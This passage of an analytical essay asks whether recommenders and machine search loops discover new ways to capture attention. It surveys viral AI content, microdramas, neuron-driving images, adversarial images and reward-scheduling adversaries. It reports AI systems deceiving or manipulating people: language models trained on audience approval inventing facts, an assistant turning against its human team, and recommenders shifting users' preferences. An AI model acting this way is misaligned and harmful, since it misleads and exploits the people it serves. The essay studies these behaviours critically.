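DiResta and Goldstein suspected that the ranking was partly responsible for the high engagement, but they couldn't inspect it, and some of the engagement was probably fake. "Life Nature" had a jump in followers before it had posted much that could explain it. Labels and demotions didn't end the wider genre, as the mall video shows. The genre's appeal may have been simpler, since *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) suggests that bright colours and rapid scene changes make AI videos hard to look away from. Television advertisers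 had used both techniques for decades.

### One-minute serial dramas

Microdramas are serials for phones, with episodes of one to three minutes. In *Audience in the Loop* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026), several creators summarised the structure as a strong opening, rapid reversals and a paywall just before the answer. The format was still niche in China in 2018, according to *Lessons from China's Short-Drama Boom* (Li, Xiong and Sun, 2026). Dao Insights' *Chinese Microdrama* reports that 700 million people there had watched one by June 2025.

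Cao and colleagues interviewed 28 people, most of whom worked on microdramas. Interviewees said they tracked completion rates, comments and the share of viewers who paid, and some released short clips to test characters and costumes before publishing the series. In one drama, *Mr. Li, please sign for your twins, a boy and a girl*, viewers kept commenting that the second male lead was more handsome than the first. The writers gave him more scenes and close-ups, and by the fourth episode likes had risen by 115%, comments by 70% and shares by 263%.

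There was no version without the extra scenes for comparison, so the series might have grown without them. One director said that teams with poor early figures buy traffic, then watch the data for about half an hour to see whether the recommender starts promoting the episode. Another director had stopped reading comments because he couldn't tell real viewers from AI. Writers were responding to popular characters long before they had dashboards. In 1836 Charles Dickens introduced a servant called Sam Weller in the fourth monthly part of *The Pickwick Papers*. Readers loved him, and he became one of the main characters.

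The stories came from an existing industry. INSEAD (2025) traces the formula behind ReelShort, a leading app outside China, to Chinese web novels. Serials and cliffhangers are older than web novels. Cao and colleagues found that teams preferred to reuse proven plots such as "rebirth revenge" and "CEO romance".

Machine selection is strongest in the advertising for short-drama apps. ReelShort launches thousands of ad variations a day, according to Liftoff, an advertising company that works with it. Martechvibe's *The Real Reason Short Dramas are Eating the App Store Charts* says that such apps continuously buy users through ads on Meta and TikTok and quickly drop whatever doesn't pay. Download growth therefore partly reflects ad spending. EMARKETER's *Microdramas turn repeat mobile viewing into new opportunities for brands* reports 1.45 billion downloads of short-drama apps in the first half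 of 2026, but forecasts only 5 million viewers in the United States for the year.

Chinese regulators removed about 25,000 series in this format in late 2022 and early 2023, but the industry kept growing. Platform moderators also judge episodes before release, so people still do part of the selecting.

### Why the cases are weak evidence

Reporters write about the posts that spread. If 1,000 pages each post 30 images a day, they produce about 11 million images in a year, and a one-in-a-million fluke will happen about eleven times. Someone who sees only those eleven will think the makers know how to make a post spread. Strange posts that spread also get more coverage than dull ones. Of the 125 pages DiResta and Goldstein studied, only 13 often posted pictures of Jesus, while 43 posted houses or cabins, and the picture with 40 million views was of a kitchen.

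A huge view count can also represent very little attention. If each view of the mall video lasted ten seconds, 362 million views would add up to about a million hours. People watch more than a billion hours of YouTube a day, so they watch a million hours in under a minute and a half. Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, reports that YouTube is also changing how it counts views.

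*Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) cites a survey by the video-editing company Kapwing, which found that 278 of 15,000 leading YouTube channels posted only AI videos. These channels were under 2% of the total but had 63 billion views together. Low-quality AI videos also made up more than a fifth of what YouTube showed a new user. A new account has no viewing history for YouTube to match, so its feed may be a fair guide to what holds people's attention in general, though not to what regular users see.

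Software other than the recommender may have selected some genres. Split-screen videos pair one clip with unrelated footage, often of the mobile game Subway Surfers. PetaPixel's *The Rise of 'Sludge' Videos* (2024) calls their origins unclear, and Study Breaks' *Is Subway Surfers a New Method of Storytelling?* (2023) traces them to scenes from the cartoon *Family Guy* shown beside mobile games. The game may have kept viewers from getting bored, or it may have made a pirated cartoon harder for copyright software to recognise. The format would look the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

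Changes in platform rules could help to separate these explanations, but so far they have been too blunt. In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Deleting a channel removes both its videos and its income, so it can't show which of the two had kept the genre going. Withdrawing only the income would be more informative. YouTube's July 2026 guidance does this for "off-putting" videos such as staged animal rescues, whether or not the maker used AI (The Desk, 2026). If people keep making such videos without pay, advertising money wasn't their main reason.

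YouTube is also asking viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop. Unlike view counts, their answers could show whether people who watch these videos to the end would rather not have seen them.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Older form | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise eggs | Prizes in packets of sweets | Probably inherited | Confectioners already sold the suspense |
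| Elsagate | Gruesome picture books | Undecided | Unknown makers, suspicious likes and fewer views than harmless videos |
| Repellent cooking | Stage magic and recipe clips | Probably inherited | A professional entertainer chose the method |
| AI images on Facebook | Barnum's mermaid, charity appeals | Probably machine-surfaced | Makers tried many subjects and repeated those that did well |
| One-minute dramas | Serial novels | Probably inherited | Writers reused a proven formula and bought much of the audience |

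Split-screen videos would also be graded undecided. The grade for the Facebook images applies to their subjects, since nobody seems to have planned a feed full of pictures of Jesus with a shrimp's body. Pity, piety and curiosity about freaks were all familiar, so the grade doesn't mean that the software found an unknown weakness. To look for a less familiar one, researchers could run a prediction test in which tabloid editors and charity fundraisers try to pick the most popular pictures from everything a few of these pages posted, including the pictures that nobody liked.

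## Experiments in which a machine searches for stimuli directly

The people who posted AI images on Facebook used software to draw the pictures, but they chose the subjects and tracked the likes themselves. In several laboratory experiments, a program does those jobs too. It makes a picture, a message or a series of rewards, records how a brain or a person responds, and uses the response to make the next one. Such a search could find stimuli that no recommender has had the chance to select, because it doesn't depend on people to upload them.

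### How the loop works

A program can search for pictures that get a strong response by using an image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. Slightly different numbers give a slightly different picture. The program starts with a few dozen lists, shows the pictures they produce, and scores each one by the response it gets. It then drops the lists with low scores, makes altered copies of the rest, and shows the next batch. After enough rounds, the scores have usually risen without anyone specifying what the pictures should show.

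Measuring people's responses is the slow part. People get bored after a few hundred trials, and some searches need hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore often train a model to imitate people, run the search against the model, and show people only the final results. This is much faster, but the search may find mistakes in the model instead of weaknesses in people.

### Pictures that excite single neurons

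In 2019 Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues ran the loop on monkeys. They put electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that responds to complex shapes, and scored each picture by how fast a neuron fired. The evolved pictures excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, but others were patterns that fitted no obvious category. Xiao and Kreiman point out in *XDream* (2020) that neuroscientists had previously chosen pictures by intuition, earlier findings and luck. This search therefore went beyond what researchers would have thought to try.

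The results of a search depend heavily on which images the generator can produce. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two searches at once for the same recording site, one using a generator of abstract textures and the other a generator of realistic objects. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second. The table gives the number of searches that clearly raised the firing rate, out of 154 pairs in two monkeys.

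| Part of the visual cortex | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first stage | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate stage | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The texture generator succeeded at all ten V1 sites where the object generator failed. Someone who had used only the object generator might have decided that there was nothing to find there.

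A neuron's fast firing doesn't show that a monkey wants to keep looking, and the experiment couldn't measure this because the monkeys had to hold their gaze still during these trials. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* provides slightly more direct evidence, reporting that evolved images resembled the parts of ordinary pictures that monkeys tended to look at. If so, the search partly recovered what already drew their gaze.

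Another experiment used monkeys' behaviour as the score. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, monkeys reported whether an implanted light had just stimulated their visual cortex. A program altered pictures and kept the versions that made the monkeys report stimulation when there had been none. It stopped when a picture fooled them at least 60% of the time, which typically took five rounds and between 1,000 and 5,000 presentations. This kind of search can therefore target an animal's decisions as well as the responses of single neurons, at least in animals trained for the task.

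Researchers have also begun to target emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a search for pictures that would strongly activate models of the human amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But a picture that strongly activates such a model may have no emotional effect on a person.

### Small changes that shift human judgements

A program can change the pixels in a photograph of an elephant so slightly that people dismiss the difference as noise, but an image-recognition network classifies the elephant as a clock with high confidence. The program calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer.

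Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether these changes also affect people. In one experiment, 389 people viewed two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they wanted. The program had altered one version so that networks would see, say, a cat in it, and the other so that they would see a truck, though the photograph showed neither. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered towards "cat" about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program changed no pixel by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and even a limit of 2 produced a reliable effect.

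People had to choose one of the two pictures, so even a very faint impression could affect their answer. The changes wouldn't make anyone mistake an elephant for a clock. But few people could have predicted which of two such pictures would seem more cat-like, so the finding probably passes the prediction test better than any headline in the Upworthy archive does.

Later studies differ on how strongly such searches can influence what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to resist small changes to an image. Searches against these networks found small alterations that strongly changed what people saw and could push them towards a category chosen in advance. Alterations from ordinary networks hardly affected people. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used a generator to build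 pictures that pairs of robust networks would classify differently, then showed them to 60 people. The people's answers matched each network's only about as often as chance. They agreed with one another about 85% of the time, so the pictures weren't meaningless to them.

The difference may lie in the task. Small changes to a real photograph keep it close to the images the network learned from, while pictures built to make two networks disagree are likely to expose errors in at least one of them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an earlier sceptical study, found that people's agreement with networks fell to near chance once the choice of images and answers was controlled. Stimuli found by searching against a model therefore need to be tested on people each time, because success with one kind of picture is weak evidence of success with another.

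### Steering people's choices with rewards

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to influence people's choices. A participant chooses between two options 100 times and sometimes earns a small reward. The designer tries to get the participant to prefer one option, the target, but has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option. A reward is lost if the participant picks the other option on that turn. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange the rewards in advance.

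In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a simple learning program chose the target option only 55% of the time under the obvious schedule, which puts all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's rewards at the end. A schedule optimized for that program reached 64%, and a neural network that adjusted the rewards after each choice reached 70%.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people until it could predict a person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then used this network to train a second program, called the adversary, which received a point each time the network chose the target option. The trained adversary played against 157 new people online, who saw a smiley face when they won a cent.

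People chose the target 70% of the time, although both options had the same number of rewards. The model imitating a person had chosen it 76.4% of the time, which suggests that some of the adversary's tricks exploited errors in the model.

Simulated games show the adversary's method. It first rewarded the target several times in a row, then only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player choosing it. It used up the other option's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that option and see them. When some simulated players tried the other option, won nothing and went straight back to the target, the adversary put a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

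The adversary's strategy was specific to human players. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead used an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm, the model imitating a human player chose the target only 58.1% of the time. *Attractor Inversion*, which reanalysed such adversaries with much smaller networks, argues that they work by changing the preference a player drifts towards over many turns, not by influencing each choice separately.

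A person might also have devised this, since giving rewards only now and then was Skinner's idea and the best human entry in the competition did just as well. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a rule that led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. The rule put rewards on the target at regular intervals, which slowly grew longer, and broke the pattern whenever the player switched. It also hid the other option's rewards while the player was following the pattern. According to *Behind RaCaS*, two doctoral students got the idea from colleagues who tried early versions and kept saying they had worked out the logic.

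People matched the machine's result and independently found its main technique. They also ran a small version of the loop, with their colleagues as subjects. The two results come from different groups of participants, so they can't show which method is better. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by the competition's organizers, nevertheless credits mathematical models with the most success. AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition* reports that the winner was a schedule based on CATIE, a model of human choice. The most likely explanation for the organizers' conclusion is that they were comparing schedules fixed in advance, while the students' rule reacted to each player.

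The students' rule also cost people money. Players who split their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. The loss was only about three cents, but it is measured evidence that people followed an attractive pattern against their own interest.

The adversary's advantage is that nobody had to think of a theory first. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks:

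- In a test of self-control, people pressed a key for one shape and held back for a rarer one. The adversary could change only when the rare shape appeared. It put more of them near the end, when people were more likely to slip. People made 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
- In an investment game, people could send money to a partner, the experimenter tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary that wanted as much money as possible returned a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last of the ten rounds.

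The second is a known confidence trick, so the machine rediscovered it. A version of the adversary meant to equalize earnings returned more and narrowed the gap between the players.

Models of people learned from data may sometimes do better than psychological theories. *Learning to Lie* (2025) placed an AI assistant in human teams, where it was honest for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. An assistant that planned its attacks with a learned model hurt the teams' scores more than one that used a psychological theory. The study had only 25 teams, and the researchers, rather than the assistant, chose the ten honest rounds.

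### Text that wins an audience

Language models can search over messages that people might see in a feed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who gave their opinions and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the writing model to produce more text like the winning version. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' opinions.

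After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests. The paper's summary reports this as a "7.5% engagement boost", though it measures simulated preferences, not clicks. The share of posts with disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. One post by the trained model said that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78.

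Disinformation appeared in about three more posts in every hundred, a real increase but a smaller one than the percentage suggests. Even if each of those posts had turned a certain defeat into a certain win, they could account for only about 3 of the 7.5 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Llama also won more contests after training, even though its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so inventing facts was not the only way to please the readers.

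The techniques were old. The invented death toll was a smaller fabrication than what the *Sun*'s editors made up in 1835, and partisan newspapers have always made attacks like the ones on "the radical progressive left" that models learned to put in campaign statements. But the training produced some of this even when the instructions told the models to be truthful. A company that trains models on audience approval may get deceptive copy without asking for it, and Facebook had the same problem with comments in 2018.

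El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated readers had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so they predicted people's overall preference well in this case. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and didn't have to spend anything.

In 2025 Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta described AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. They trained a scoring model on how often people had clicked on different versions of the same advertisement, then trained AdLlama to write text that would score well. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with a model trained to imitate good advertisements. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about three times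 in a hundred.

This is the closest published case to a machine searching freely for ways to capture attention on a working platform, because a machine proposed the words and real clicks influenced what it proposed. But advertisers still decided which versions to run, and one can't tell from a higher click rate why people clicked. As with the language model trained on Upworthy's clicks, nobody has yet shown that the gain in clicks came from a new technique.

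### Recommenders that change what people want

Russell suggests that a recommender could go beyond better advertising and make people easier to please by changing their preferences. Whether this improves the recommender's results depends on how far into the future it optimizes.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of posts in a varied feed. The user clicks on only 20% of angry political posts at first, but becomes more partisan after seeing ten of them and then clicks on 50%. Over 100 posts, the varied feed gets 30 clicks and a feed of angry posts gets 47 (10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5). Software that maximizes only the chance of the next click will stay with the varied feed, but it would get more clicks from the angry feed if it maximized the total over more than 15 posts.

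In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh built a simulated news recommender in which early recommendations could polarize users. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users and then show them posts that suited their new views. A year later Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also found that recommenders optimized over a long horizon moved simulated users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Penalizing such shifts reduced them, and the recommenders still produced engagement.

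These simulations are good evidence about the algorithms but poor evidence about people, because the researchers built the weakness into the simulated users. The strategy fails if real preferences barely move after a few dozen posts, or if they move in a direction that makes people harder to predict.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated this in a deployed system. The nearest case is probably Reinforce, a YouTube recommender that the New York Times described in 2019. Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, had told a conference that it could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending familiar content, and that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. That sounds like Russell's warning, but we can't tell from total views whether the recommender manipulated users' interests or helped them find new ones, because a user who discovers a love of woodworking videos will also watch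 more.

A company could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning users to a recommender with a long horizon or to one that considers only the next response. After several months, the company would show both groups the same varied selection of posts. It would support his claim if people in the long-horizon group had become more predictable and said they regretted how their tastes had changed.

### How much each search can vary

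| Search | What it can vary | Feedback | Horizon | Did real people respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-driving pictures (Wang and Ponce) | Any picture the generator can draw | Firing of one recording site | One picture | No, monkeys did |
| Subtle image changes (Veerabadran and colleagues) | Every pixel, within a small limit | Exact output of neural networks | One picture | Only after the search |
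| Choice adversary (Dezfouli and colleagues) | When 50 rewards appear | Choices of an imitation person | 100 choices | Only after training |
| Competing messages (El and Zou) | Any short text | Votes and comments from simulated readers | One message | Only for sales pitches |
| AdLlama | Any short advertising text | A scoring model trained on real clicks | One advertisement | Yes |
| Preference-shifting simulations | Which items to show, and when | Simulated clicks | Many recommendations | No |
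| Deployed recommender | Which uploads to show, and in what order | Clicks, watch time and comments | Usually one response, sometimes longer | Yes, constantly |

The recommender has by far the best feedback but one of the narrowest sets of options. It can't alter a frame, rewrite a sentence or make a new video. Anything new it finds must be an unusual item, a new match between item and person, or a new sequence of items.

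A feed that picks 40 videos from 1,000 candidates can produce roughly 10¹²⁰ different sequences. But software that scores each video separately and sorts the results never compares these sequences, so it could miss a powerful one even if all 40 videos were available.

For these reasons, a shortage of new exploits in feeds is weak evidence about what a freer search would find. The earlier Bayes' rule example assumed that a capable search would have a 50% chance of finding something, so a careful search that found nothing reduced a 20% belief to 12%. If having to choose among uploads lowers that chance to 10%, finding nothing reduces the belief only to 19%. The ten failures in V1 are a small, real example of the mistake of reading too much into a limited search.

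This argument is limited because people upload an enormous variety of material and keep changing it to suit the ranking, so the pool is much less restricted than a fixed library. A simple technique that works on most people and needs only an ordinary camera would probably have turned up by now. The argument is stronger for techniques that need exact control over a picture or a long sequence. Generative models are also removing the restriction, since a platform can now use them to write or draw material that the pool lacks.

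### Small, brief and artificial

A sceptic can reply that these experiments found very little that matters outside a laboratory. Veerabadran's images moved choices by only a few percentage points, whether people compared two nearly identical pictures or classified a single one shown briefly. Dezfouli's players clicked on squares for a cent at a time and had no reason to care which one they preferred. In the test of self-control, participants made about two extra errors in 350 trials. AdLlama was the only search aimed at attention on a real platform. Nobody measured whether people stayed longer than they wanted to, so none of the results is an attention exploit as defined at the start.

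This objection is a strong reason not to treat the experiments as proof that machines can take over people's evenings, but a weaker reason to expect that they can't. Most of these programs ran their searches on simulated people, worked for a single session, and had very little to offer. These restrictions partly explain the size of the effects. The choice adversary could not give the target option any extra rewards, yet participants still chose it more than twice as often as the alternative.

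The missing experiment would run the loop on real people with short videos. A generator would make variations and score them by how long people watched, and researchers would later ask the viewers whether they were glad they had watched. If that took 5,000 presentations of ten seconds each, as many as the longer searches on monkeys used, one volunteer would need almost 14 hours. A large platform could spread the same number over its users in moments, but averaging over thousands of people favours the broad appeals that newspapers and advertisers already know. Finding a weakness peculiar to one person would take either those 14 hours of viewing or a very good model of that person.
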